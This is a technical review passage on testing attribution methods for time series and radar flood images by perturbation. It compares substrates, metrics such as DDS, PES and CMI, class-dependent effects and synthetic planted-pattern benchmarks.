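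Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tested seven attribution methods with 16 perturbation methods. Nine of these replace single time points, and seven replace subsequences a tenth as long as the series. They replaced the points with the highest scores, lowered the cut-off step by step, and counted how many predictions changed class. A higher count is better. These are some of their results for FordA, a dataset with 3,601 training recordings from engine sensors:

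| What replaces the top-ranked points | Occlusion | Saliency | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, single points | 2,029 | 1,744 | 1,746 | 1,743 |
| Random values, single points | 1,641 | 1,744 | 1,744 | 1,743 |
| Zero, subsequences | 1,807 | 1,743 | 1,789 | 1,743 |
| Extremely low value, subsequences | 1,639 | 2,088 | 1,768 | 2,049 |

Across the full set, occlusion came first with all six zero and mean fills and last with the other ten. This is probably because occlusion needs a substrate of its own, and Rezaei and Liu list it among the methods that usually assume zero, so the explanation and the test use the same substrate or nearly the same one. That doesn't guarantee first place, since occlusion came last with all 16 fills on the other two datasets.

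Many of the other counts are almost identical, just below half of the 3,601 recordings. This would happen if the network put nearly every heavily altered recording in the same class, in which case little can be learned about the attributions from the count. The pattern is the same for FordB, a similar dataset, where many counts are 1,777 out of 3,636. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their FordB network recognises one class by a shortcut and assigns everything else to the other. They also used training data, on which the FordB network was 99 per cent accurate, compared with 70 per cent on the test data.

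They concluded that one perturbation method is not enough to choose an attribution method, and recommended combining several.

### Four faults in the most-relevant-first curve

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, followed that advice on a much larger scale. They also argue that removing only the most relevant points, as many earlier tests did, is unreliable. They find four faults in the usual score, the area under the most-relevant-first curve:

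1. A bad substrate can look excellent. If it pushes the series far from the training data, the model's confidence may fall from 1 to 0 after one or two replacements, wherever they are.
2. The area means little without a comparison. A random ranking also makes the curve fall, and the fall can look plausible on its own.
3. A reversed ranking just looks bad. If an attribution method consistently puts the least important points at the top, one could correct it by turning the ranking upside down, but the area doesn't reveal this.
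4. An average can hide inconsistency. The attribution method may work very well for one class and fail for the rest.

The least-relevant-first curve reveals the first three. In *Perturbation Effect*, Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) proposed two measures that use both curves, and the 2025 study combines them into a third measure.

The *Decaying Degradation Score* (DDS) is the gap between the curves, with more weight on the early steps:

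DDS = (1 / DDS_max) · Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

DDS_max = Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here Lᵢ is the model's output at step i when the least relevant regions are replaced first, and Mᵢ is its output when the most relevant are replaced first. Dividing by the largest possible sum keeps the score between −1 and 1. That sum starts at step 2, presumably because step 1 is the unaltered series, where the two outputs are equal. With 20 replacements, the first ten account for 93 per cent of the weight. The score is near 0 if the substrate ruins every prediction or the ranking is random, and negative if the ranking is reversed.

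The *Perturbation Effect Size* (PES) measures consistency:

PES = (number of series with DDS > 0 − number with DDS < 0) / number of series

The *Consistency-Magnitude Index* (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the two, ignoring their signs:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|) if DDS and PES have the same sign, and 0 if their signs differ

The harmonic mean penalises a low value in either measure. An average DDS of 0.4 and a PES of 0.9 give a CMI of 0.55, while a DDS of 0.05 with the same PES gives only 0.09.

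Ignoring the signs brings back the third fault. Reversing a ranking swaps the two curves, which changes the signs of DDS and PES but not the CMI. In the two-feature model, ranking x₁ first would therefore give the same CMI as ranking x₂ first under every substrate. The CMI needs to be reported with the sign of the DDS, because otherwise a consistently wrong explanation can get the highest score.

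As a check, Šimić and colleagues computed the index for an untrained network, where no ranking should beat another. The highest value was 0.006, compared with 0.451 for a trained network of the same design. The index therefore stays low when no ranking is better than another, but this doesn't show that a high value identifies the right explanation.

### Which substrates did well

The main experiment used five datasets with one measurement per time step. FordA and FordB each have two balanced classes, ECG1 and ECG2 are fetal heart recordings with many classes, and Wafer is an anomaly-detection task with imbalanced classes. The five architectures were two convolutional networks (ResNet and Inception), a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an LSTM, which reads the series in order, and a vision transformer (ViT) adapted to time series. For each combination of dataset and architecture, Šimić and colleagues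 trained 30 networks and kept the five that scored best on the test set.

They explained every test series with 12 attribution methods, including one that assigns random scores. They then replaced regions covering 2.5 or 10 per cent of the series, in both removal orders, and stopped halfway through. They count 27,600 passes over the test sets, although two of the attribution methods run only on the convolutional networks.

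The 23 perturbation methods differ only in their substrate, which is what they put in the gap left by the removed values. Some use a constant, such as zero, the mean of the series or the value just before the gap. Some add noise, reverse the order of the values or turn the signal upside down. Two smooth the signal, and nine interpolate across the gap or copy neighbouring stretches. Two are deliberately bad and insert a value 100 times as large as anything in the series, either positive or negative.

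The suitability of a substrate is the highest CMI that any attribution method achieves with it. The table gives the two best substrates in each of nine settings with the smaller region size. Scores are averages over five networks, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. Zero and the series mean have identical scores, so they share a place.

| Dataset and architecture | Best substrate | CMI | Next best | CMI |
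|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | Straight line across the gap | 0.453 ± 0.019 | Value before the gap | 0.435 ± 0.017 |
| FordB, ResNet | Mean of the replaced region | 0.526 ± 0.036 | Zero / series mean | 0.503 ± 0.058 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Laplace filter | 0.460 ± 0.160 | Zero / series mean | 0.398 ± 0.104 |
| ECG2, ResNet | Copy of the stretch before | 0.718 ± 0.084 | Copy of the less similar neighbour | 0.695 ± 0.066 |
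| ECG1, ResNet | Copy of the stretch before | 0.813 ± 0.036 | Copy of the less similar neighbour | 0.775 ± 0.039 |
| ECG1, Inception | Zero / series mean | 0.716 ± 0.061 | Laplace filter | 0.714 ± 0.060 |
| ECG1, LSTM | Copy from both sides | 0.772 ± 0.037 | Signal with 25 per cent noise | 0.751 ± 0.033 |
| ECG1, MLP | Signal with 50 per cent noise | 0.834 ± 0.008 | Zero / series mean | 0.751 ± 0.008 |
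| ECG1, ViT | Zero / series mean | 0.773 ± 0.016 | Laplace filter | 0.772 ± 0.017 |

Most gaps between first and second place are about one standard deviation or less, so the winner is often uncertain. The MLP result is much clearer. The gaps between good and bad substrates are also large. On ECG1 with ResNet, for example, the worst substrate scored 0.003.

Averaged over all results, the best substrates were zero, the series mean and the Laplace filter, and Šimić and colleagues recommend these three as defaults. The three are nearly the same substrate, at least on smooth data. Zero and the series mean tie because they are identical when a series averages zero. Schlegel and Keim also report identical counts for the two throughout. The Laplace filter replaces each value xᵢ with xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁, which is close to zero wherever the signal is smooth. This probably explains its near-ties with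 zero on the heart recordings. The filter also computes its output from the values it is supposed to remove, so it fails Covert and colleagues' criterion for removal.

The two smoothing methods did worst on average, no better than the deliberately bad substrates. This makes sense, because smoothing keeps the trend. Blur did better on FordA and FordB, where noise may help distinguish the classes.

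The usual order did not hold on Wafer. Averaged over architectures, the best substrates were the upside-down signal, full random noise and the two deliberately bad ones, although the results varied a lot between networks. The same bad substrates scored 0.000 for a ResNet on FordA. Šimić and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection needs strong perturbations, but Wafer is their only anomaly dataset. The result also conflicts with their claim, about a later example, that a high CMI means a substrate removes the relevant information without shifting the data much, since a value 100 times too large is a huge shift. A high CMI shows that the test separates the two ends of a ranking, which can happen on very unrealistic inputs.

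### What the network has learned

ResNet and Inception are both convolutional networks with about 95 per cent accuracy on ECG1, but different substrates suit them. Šimić and colleagues infer that a substrate's suitability depends on which properties of the data the network has learned to use. They suggest that the two architectures detect patterns of different widths. They also warn that a generative model trained on the same data could still produce a poor substrate for a given network.

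The results show that the data alone don't determine the best substrate. The rest of the explanation is a hypothesis, because the study didn't examine what each network relied on, and none of the 23 substrates came from a generative model. The best substrate also differed between classes in the same dataset, which *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates with synthetic data.

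No attribution method ranked first everywhere either. Feature ablation, which occludes one time point at a time, had the best average rank on four of the five architectures (between 1.1 and 1.3 out of ten methods). On the MLP it averaged 3.0, behind DeepLIFT at 2.2. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, averaged 1.8 on ResNet but 8.1 on the vision transformer. On the Wafer dataset, integrated gradients ranked narrowly ahead of feature ablation (1.8 against 2.2). Grad-CAM nearly matched feature ablation on the convolutional networks, where it is much faster to compute.

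In their first example after the main experiment, Šimić and colleagues applied their procedure to a new dataset of epileptic seizures and everyday movements recorded by a wrist-worn accelerometer. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first and DeepLIFT second, both ahead of feature ablation, the default choice.

### How much the region size mattered

Region size had little effect on the ranking of attribution methods. Across all architectures, only feature ablation and integrated gradients changed significantly, but they stayed in first and second place. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM overtook feature ablation when the regions were larger, perhaps because its blurrier maps suit wider regions.

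The effect on the substrates was much larger. Increasing the region size from 2.5 to 10 per cent lowered the best substrate's CMI by about 0.32 on FordA and 0.22 on FordB, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on the other datasets. Copies of neighbouring stretches were the best substrate for FordA with small regions but a poor one with large regions. Cubic interpolation gained 0.25 on ECG1 and 0.21 on ECG2 with the larger regions, becoming the best substrate for both.

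Blücher and colleagues had found that, in photographs, the number of regions mattered about as much as the substrate when they removed the most relevant regions first. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Šimić and colleagues, who tried only two region sizes and compared rankings only after averaging over 23 substrates. That averaging can hide changes under individual substrates.

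They recommend small regions because the CMI is higher, and call the results more faithful. But the explanations are the same at both sizes, so using smaller regions doesn't make them more faithful. It does make the test separate the attribution methods more sharply, which is useful.

### Choosing a substrate before knowing whether it works

These results create a circular problem, which Šimić and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher has to choose the perturbation method before running the test, but can only tell from the results whether the method was suitable.

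Their solution is to run several varied substrates and give more weight to those that turn out to work. Each substrate p produces a ranking of the attribution methods by CMI. If X(a, p) is the rank of attribution method a under that substrate, its final score is

Rank(a) = Σₚ wₚ X(a, p) / Σₚ wₚ, where wₚ = (highest CMI of any attribution method under p)²

The lowest score is best. Squaring widens the differences in weight. In the study's toy example, the series mean gets more than 80 times the weight of random noise. This protects well against a substrate that ruins every prediction, because no attribution method can score well with it, so its weight falls to almost nothing.

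But the weight depends on a *single* attribution method, the one that does best. A substrate that suits only one method can therefore get a large weight. Here is an invented example with three attribution methods and two substrates, P and Q:

| Attribution method | CMI with P | CMI with Q | Unweighted average rank | Weighted average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (1st) | 0.40 (3rd) | 2.0 | 1.47 |
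| B | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.50 (1st) | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| C | 0.10 (3rd) | 0.45 (2nd) | 2.5 | 2.76 |

All three methods do reasonably well with Q, but only A does well with P. Yet A's score alone gives P a weight of 0.81, against 0.25 for Q, and A overtakes B. That would be the right outcome if A were much more faithful, but not if A scored well only because its explanations were also made with P. The rule can't tell these two cases apart, because the numbers would be the same in both.

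Something similar may have happened in the main experiment. Šimić and colleagues ran the attribution methods with the default settings of Captum, a software library, in which feature ablation fills with zero. Feature ablation, the winning method, therefore used the same substrate as the tests that tended to count most. The match can't fully explain its lead, because feature ablation also came first for a ResNet on FordA when the test repeated the value before the gap. LIME and KernelSHAP also fill with zero by default, and they did badly. But the study never varied the substrate inside the attribution methods, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from the match.

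Including both zero and the series mean would make this worse, because the same test would count twice. The guidelines recommend only one of them, but they pair it with the Laplace filter, which is often nearly the same.

One can also use several substrates and keep the results separate. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes each patch of a series by a set of weights over learned concepts, ranks the patches once, and runs deletion with three substrates: all zeros, equal weights, and the average weights from the training data. The last two add up to 1, as valid weights must, but the zeros do not, so comparing the results shows whether they depend on using an invalid input.

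### Referee classifiers

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) averages over models as well as replacement series. It uses an explanation to decide which points of the test series to replace, then measures how much accuracy several independent "referee" classifiers lose. It uses four of timeXplain's replacement series (local mean, global mean, local noise and global noise) and chooses the referees from five very different candidates, keeping those whose accuracy is at least average or at least 90 per cent.

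For every pair of referee and substrate, they rescale the areas under the accuracy curves to run from 0 to 1. They then average over the pairs, rescale again and reverse the scale to get an "explanation power" between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).

Two of their results show the risk of relying on a single test. On their hardest synthetic dataset, the true explanation ranked sixth out of ten when they used only the local mean or only local noise, but first when they used all four substrates. On a dataset of recorded jumps, a random explanation scored best with a ResNet referee that had 92 per cent accuracy, and adding other referees reduced the ResNet's influence.

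The rescaling gives each pair equal weight, even when its original scores barely differ. Šimić and colleagues give such tests little weight, but they let one attribution method determine that weight, which the rescaling avoids.

Nguyen and colleagues also want explanations that are informative about the dataset, not ones that are faithful to one model. If a network relies on an unusual pattern that the referees do not use, a faithful explanation of that network will score badly. One of the explanations Nguyen and colleagues tested comes directly from the weights of MrSEQL, a classifier that is interpretable by design, so it should describe that classifier fairly well. Its average power over 15 real datasets was 0.31, below the 0.37 of the random explanation. If what a network has learned matters as much as Šimić and colleagues believe, averaging over other models discards part of what a faithful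 explanation should capture.

### Opposite verdicts on KernelSHAP

Šimić and colleagues advise against KernelSHAP for networks that read raw time series. For a ResNet on FordA, with gaps filled by the value before them, KernelSHAP scored 0.005, below the 0.009 of a random ranking. Schlegel and Keim recommend KernelSHAP because it changed the most predictions on FordB (3,472 of 3,636) and on their third dataset, ElectricDevices (8,906 of 8,926). In the referee study, SHAP applied to the ROCKET classifier had the highest average power, 0.84.

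Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that they use several measures that are not equivalent, and counting changed predictions is quite different from comparing two removal orders. KernelSHAP's record on FordB came from replacing subsequences. If each high-scoring point causes a whole subsequence to be replaced, scattered high scores will destroy more of the recording than concentrated ones, so a noisy explanation will change more predictions. Consistent with this, Schlegel and Keim found that the FordB predictions changed only after many values had been perturbed. They did not compare KernelSHAP with a random ranking, so its apparent win could be partly due to noise in its explanations.

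The settings probably matter too. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that KernelSHAP becomes noisy when it scores many slices of a series from few samples, and their own experiments used at most 30 slices and 1,000 samples. The referee study used SHAP software from the same framework. Captum's defaults treat every time point as a separate slice and draw only a few dozen samples, far too few for a FordA recording with 500 points. The poor scores in the 2025 study may therefore reflect those defaults more than KernelSHAP itself.

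## Synthetic time series: testing against known important features

Šimić and colleagues warned that an average perturbation score can hide differences between the classes of a dataset. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found such differences in four standard collections of time series. The substrates with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

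Three of the collections (FordA, FordB and Wafer) have two classes, and ElectricDevices has seven. Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and InceptionTime, a convolutional network built for time series, on each collection. They explained the models' predictions for 300 test series per class with four gradient-based attribution methods and occlusion, then replaced time points in steps of 2 per cent, up to half the series, in both removal orders. The replacement values included zero, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the average of the most recent values, and constants from −2 to 2.

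Their *degradation score* (DS) is the average gap between the two output curves. It weights every step equally but is otherwise the same as the decaying score of Šimić and colleagues.

To take account of class differences, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty. With two classes, the adjusted score is

DS_c = mean DS − α·Δ, where Δ = ½ · |DS₁ − DS₀|

DS₀ and DS₁ are the mean scores of the two classes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They use α = 1. When both classes have the same number of series, the overall mean lies halfway between DS₀ and DS₁, and Δ is half the distance between them. The adjusted score is then simply the score of the *worse* class, so one can work out both class scores from the published averages. These are some of the results for occlusion:

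| Dataset and network | Substrate in the test | Mean DS | Worse class (DS_c) | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | Uniform noise | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.038 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Average of recent values | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |

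Each of these substrates except uniform noise had the best average among the six non-constant or zero fills for its dataset and network, but almost all of the score comes from one class.

A high average and a large class difference occur together partly because of arithmetic. If one class always scores about 0, the other must score about twice the average, so the difference grows with the average. Uniform noise on FordA has a small class difference mainly because the test barely separates the two removal orders for either class.

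The average also depends on how common each class is. About 89 per cent of the Wafer test series belong to one class. In the last row of the table, the average over the full test set would be about 0.56 if the common class had the higher score and about 0.10 if the rare class did, even with the same explanations and substrate.

The penalty works less well with many classes, because it averages the differences over all pairs of classes. Suppose six of seven classes score 1 and the seventh scores 0. The mean is 0.86, and the penalty lowers it only to 0.71, even though the test fails completely for one class. Baer and colleagues warn that their results for ElectricDevices may understate the class differences for this reason, and recommend also reporting scores by class.

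### Substrates that resemble one class

Baer and colleagues suspect that a network associates some replacement values with a particular class. If the network associates zeros with class 0, replacing the important part of a class 0 series with zeros may leave the prediction unchanged or even strengthen it. The test would then give a good explanation a low score. Such an association would also fit the near-identical counts in Schlegel and Keim's results on FordA.

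The constant substrates give some support to this idea. All the series have an average of zero, so the constants −1.5 and 1.5 are equally far from it. For occlusion with InceptionTime, the adjusted scores with the negative and positive constants were −0.423 and 0.040 on Wafer, −0.106 and 0.001 on FordA, and −0.074 and 0.013 on FordB. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size, as one would expect if some values count as evidence for a class.

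But a class difference could also be real, because an attribution method may explain one class better than the other. To settle the question, we would need to know which points are important, and real recordings aren't labeled with that information.

### Eight datasets with a planted pattern

In June 2025 the same four researchers followed up with synthetic data. Each series was 150 steps of noise with one pattern planted in it, either a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. Both classes contained the pattern, but in class 1 it was stronger in four of the datasets and lasted longer in the other four. They again trained a ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. For the perturbation test they used zeros and Gaussian noise matched to the background.

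Because the location of the planted pattern is known, explanations can also be evaluated with a second measure that needs no substrate. *Precision* is the share of the highest-ranked time steps that lie inside the pattern, and *recall* is the share of the pattern that those steps cover. Gradually lowering the cut-off for the highest-ranked steps gives a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve is high when the explanation ranks the pattern above the noise.

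A random ranking gets an area of about p, the share of the series that the pattern occupies, so rankings would score higher by chance on longer patterns. Normalising the area A, for instance as (A − p)/(1 − p), removes this advantage. A random ranking then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The test against known features favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the perturbation test favoured class 0 in six. The two tests disagreed in five datasets: the three where pulses, sine waves or trends differ in strength, and the two where sine waves or trends differ in length. The average correlations between the two scores, by dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

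The dataset with sine waves of different strengths shows the conflict well, because both networks were almost always right on it (99.7 per cent for the ResNet and 100 per cent for InceptionTime). Each cell gives the score for class 0, then class 1:

| Network and attribution method | Overlap with the planted pattern | DS with zeros | DS with matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradients | 0.219 / 0.357 | 0.511 / 0.043 | 0.266 / 0.083 |
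| ResNet, integrated gradients | 0.170 / 0.262 | 0.778 / −0.067 | 0.551 / −0.072 |
| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 / 0.681 | 0.561 / 0.231 | 0.334 / 0.229 |
| InceptionTime, gradients | 0.139 / 0.573 | 0.371 / 0.453 | 0.230 / 0.458 |
| InceptionTime, integrated gradients | 0.256 / 0.645 | 0.537 / 0.415 | 0.383 / 0.412 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 / 0.681 | 0.417 / 0.428 | 0.261 / 0.434 |

The overlap favours class 1 in every row. The perturbation test favours class 0 in every ResNet row but mostly favours class 1 on InceptionTime. The other datasets are similar. Excluding level shifts, where many scores are low, the perturbation scores averaged over methods and substrates favour class 0 in all six datasets on the ResNet but in only two of the six on InceptionTime. The headline result of six datasets out of eight therefore depends heavily on the ResNet.

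This is more evidence that perturbation scores depend on what the network has learned, as Šimić and colleagues concluded from comparing substrates. It also limits how far the result generalises, since a study with two other networks might have produced a different majority.

### Why matched noise did not solve the problem

Noise matched to the background did not reduce the conflict between the overlap and the perturbation test overall, which suggests that unrealistic inputs were not its main cause. The six datasets without level shifts give 36 comparisons for each substrate (six datasets, two networks and three attribution methods). The overlap favours class 1 in 33 of them, while the perturbation test favours it in 17 with zeros and only 11 with matched noise. In the sine-wave dataset, matched noise did narrow the class difference on the ResNet for all three attribution methods, and it changed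 the result for integrated gradients on InceptionTime.

A likely reason is that matching the background makes each replaced point look ordinary, but not the series as a whole. Every training series contains a pattern, so replacing the pattern with noise produces a series that belongs to neither class. The network still assigns it to one of them.

Explanations are hard to test for whichever class the network assigns to pattern-free noise. If that is class 0, removing the pattern from a class 0 series changes the network's output little, so even a perfect explanation gets a low score. Removing the pattern from a class 1 series changes the prediction to class 0, so an equally good explanation gets a high score. The ResNet and InceptionTime may have different default classes. One could check this by giving each network pure background noise and recording which class it predicts.

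Partial removal can also mislead when the classes differ in pattern length. Replacing the end of a long pattern with noise may turn it into a plausible short one, so that the replaced points look realistic and also carry evidence for class 0. Patches from other images pose the same danger in photographs, but here plain noise is enough to cause it.

The number of steps perturbed also differs between classes in the length datasets, so the two degradation scores average over different numbers of replacements. The test procedure could therefore cause part of the class difference in those datasets, but it can't explain the whole conflict, because three of the five conflicting datasets vary only in strength.

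### The network may use only part of the pattern

The overlap score also has a weakness. An explanation must cover the whole planted pattern to get full marks, but a network may need only part of it. Suppose a series has ten steps, with a level shift in steps 4 to 7, and the network uses only steps 4 and 7, the edges of the shift. A faithful explanation gives those two steps equal scores and every other step zero. Its precision is 1 for the first half of the recall and 0.4 for the second half, because the eight steps tied at zero are all added at once. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which becomes 0.5 after normalisation, whereas an explanation that wrongly marks all four steps of the shift gets 1.

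Something similar probably happened with the level shifts. InceptionTime classified every test series correctly when the shifts differed in length, yet the average overlap was about −0.01, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the attribution methods highlighted the change points instead of the whole shift. InceptionTime had its lowest accuracy, 72.3 per cent, on pulses of different strengths, where the average overlap was the highest in the experiment (about 0.53). It may have located the pulse but estimated its height wrongly. High accuracy and high overlap can therefore each occur without the other.

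Some of the class difference in overlap may also come from the attribution methods. Integrated gradients with a zero reference multiplies an average gradient by the input value, so a stronger pattern tends to get higher scores even if the network is equally sensitive to a weaker one. This multiplication can't be the only cause, because plain gradients don't include it and also favoured class 1 in the sine-wave dataset.

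### When planted features are a fair test

Baer (2026) describes *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating synthetic time series, and gives the usual justification for testing explanations against the planted pattern. If the pattern is the only difference between the classes and the network is highly accurate, the network probably relies on the pattern. Baer warns that this argument fails when the generation process leaves some other difference between the classes.

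Normalisation can create such a difference. Suppose the background noise has a standard deviation of 1, and adding the pattern raises the standard deviation of the whole series to 1.2 in class 0 and 1.5 in class 1. Dividing each series by its own standard deviation then reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.83 in class 0 and 0.67 in class 1. A network could identify the class from this difference at steps outside the planted window, and an explanation that correctly highlighted those steps would get a lower overlap score.

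*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even without such a shortcut, a network is not guaranteed to use the features that define the labels. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores built into a synthetic dataset disagree with the decision plane of a small network trained on it.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object both to fixed lists of important features and to perturbation tests. A fixed list stays the same when the model changes, although the correct explanation may change. Perturbation tests respond to the model, but also to its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. For tabular data, the paper proposes measuring how well the model's prediction can be recovered from the dataset using the features an explanation ranks highest. This needs no substrate,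 but it can reward a feature that the model ignores if that feature is strongly correlated with one it uses.

Planted features remain in use. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which introduces an interpretable classifier, plants one or two short motifs in four-channel series and adds distractors that compete with the true evidence. It measures the precision and recall of explanations only on series that the network classified correctly. This restriction excludes some cases in which the network missed the motif, but the network can still reach a correct prediction through a shortcut.

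A more direct solution is to measure what the planted pattern does to the network. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that produced the label from the features that influence the model, and build their ground truth from the second. They remove a planted component and record the change in the output:

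g = f(x) − f(x without the component)

Researchers who control how a synthetic time series is generated can remove a component without leaving the artefacts that a crude replacement would create. The resulting importance score depends on the network, so a component the network ignores gets a score of zero.

This improves on a fixed window, but it doesn't remove the default-class problem. If every training series contains a pattern, a series without one is still unlike the training data, however cleanly the researcher removes it. Removing one component at a time can also miss important evidence. If either of two patterns is enough for the prediction, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so both get a score of zero.

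## Flood detection from radar images: one prediction, contradictory maps

In the synthetic time series, plain noise could count as evidence for one of the two classes. Radar images of floods have a similar problem, because almost any brightness a researcher inserts looks like either water or dry ground. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (July 2026), Anastasia Schlegel and Ronny Hänsch used five substrates and patches of several sizes and shapes to explain a flood-detection network's output. (She is not the Schlegel who studied time series with Keim.) In some images, water appeared to support the network's prediction with one substrate and to count against it with another.

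The images come from Sentinel-1, a radar satellite mission that sends out microwaves and records how much of the signal returns. Calm water reflects most of the signal away from the satellite and looks dark, while rougher ground looks brighter. Bonafilia, Tellman and colleagues (2020) note in *Sen1Floods11* that flooded vegetation and towns can instead return more signal than usual, because the microwaves bounce off both the water and a stem or wall. Mountain shadows can also look as dark as a lake.

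The *Sen1Floods11* dataset has 446 hand-labelled radar images from eleven floods. Each is 512 by 512 pixels, or about 5 kilometres across. Analysts made the labels by correcting water maps computed from optical satellite images taken within two days of the radar images. Schlegel and Hänsch used 60 per cent of the hand-labelled images to train a U-Net, a type of convolutional network, to classify each pixel as water or background. They split the rest equally between validation and testing.

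### Scoring a patch when every pixel has its own prediction

A photograph classifier gives one probability for "dog", but the U-Net gives a separate probability of water for each pixel. The user therefore has to specify which part of the output the explanation is about. Schlegel and Hänsch use the area that the network originally predicted to be water. The relevance of patch i is

rᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) · Σ [y(p) − yᵢ(p)]

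The sum runs over every pixel p in the predicted water but *outside* patch i, and Nᵢ is the number of such pixels. y(p) is the original probability of water at p, and yᵢ(p) is the probability after patch i has been replaced. A positive score means that replacing the patch lowered the network's confidence in the remaining water, so the patch had supported the prediction. A negative score means that the network's confidence rose, so the patch had disturbed the prediction.

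Leaving out the patch avoids counting the large changes inside it, which happen because its pixels have new values. But the score for a piece of lake then shows only how much that piece helps the network recognise the rest of the lake, not whether the network recognises the piece itself as water. If a patch covers all the water in the image, Nᵢ is 0 and the score is undefined.

The averaging also affects the size of the scores. Suppose replacing a patch lowers the probability of water by 0.5 at 200 nearby pixels and changes nothing else. The patch's score is 0.1 if there are 1,000 water pixels outside it, but 0.001 if there are 100,000. Schlegel and Hänsch found low scores in images that were mostly water and high scores in images with little water, and the averaging may explain some of that difference.

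### What each substrate puts into a radar image

| Substrate | What fills the patch | Over background | Over water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | The lowest value in the radar channel | Inserts something like very dark water | Removes the natural variation of water |
| Class mean | The average of the background pixels | Smooths the texture | Turns water into background |
| Local constant | One value drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels | Usually inserts background | Inserts water in a large lake, often background in a narrow river |
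| Patch from another image | A random patch from elsewhere in the dataset | Usually inserts different background | Usually turns water into background |
| Shuffled pixels | The patch's own pixels in random order | Keeps the brightness, scrambles the texture | Does the same, and mixes the two classes at a shoreline |

With the channel minimum, most patches appeared to support the prediction, and background patches scored higher than water patches. Anyone who saw only this map would conclude that the network relies mainly on dry ground to detect floods.

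The background patches in an image also had nearly the same scores, whatever their distance from the water. If the map showed which pieces of ground helped the network find water, a riverbank should score differently from a hillside several kilometres away. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute the uniform scores to the substrate's extreme value. The network responds to a dark, water-like patch that contrasts with its surroundings, largely regardless of what the patch covers.

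A substrate can resemble a class in optical images too. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) covered part of the farmland in a satellite picture with a black rectangle, and the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the picture black, the score was still 0.38. They point out that these scenes have no neutral background, because every region belongs to some type of land cover. In some satellite data, zero isn't a realistic measurement. It has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and there is always some radiation in the near-infrared.

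The local constant and the patch from another image gave maps much like those made with the class mean. A patch drawn at random from another image is usually background, because most of the dataset is background, and Schlegel and Hänsch averaged the maps from several draws. The local constant differed most from the class mean in images with a lot of water, where a patch's surroundings are often water too.

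They suggest that an explanation is more credible when different substrates give similar maps. But the maps from these three substrates agree largely because the substrates insert similar content, so the agreement is weak evidence for the explanation. In the time-series tests, zero, the series mean and the Laplace filter were redundant in the same way.

Shuffling changes little in open water or unbroken background, so the scores there are modest. At a shoreline, shuffling randomly mixes water and background, and the network becomes less confident about the nearby water. The resulting map traces the shorelines and highlights rivers narrower than the patch.

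Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that the network relies on continuous boundaries as well as brightness. This is plausible, but real landscapes rarely contain a random mixture of water and background pixels, so the network may be reacting partly to an out-of-distribution input.

### Five clusters and their changes of sign

The effect of a substrate also varied from image to image. Schlegel and Hänsch described each image by seven properties and plotted the images with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Three of the properties were the water's share of the image, the size of the largest body of water, and the irregularity of the water bodies (squared perimeter divided by area). The other four were the mean and standard deviation of the relevance scores in maps made with the class mean, calculated separately for water and background. They identified five clusters in the plot.

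| Cluster | Water in the image | Water score, class mean | Background score, class mean | Pattern with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Extremely high coverage | Negative | Near zero or positive | Background above water |
| II | High coverage, mainly wide rivers | Positive | Negative | Water negative, background positive |
| III | Moderate coverage, mainly narrow rivers | Negative, varies widely | Near zero or negative | Mostly positive, highest around water |
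| IV | Low coverage, tiny branches and fragments | Negative | Near zero or negative | Mostly positive, highest around water |
| V | Extremely low coverage, isolated spots | Positive | Near zero or negative | Mostly positive, highest around water |

Cluster II has the clearest contradiction. With the class mean, water supports the prediction and background disturbs it, but with shuffled pixels the signs are reversed. With the channel minimum, both classes mostly support the prediction. The network and images are the same in all three cases, so the differences in the explanation come from the substrate, as in the two-feature model.

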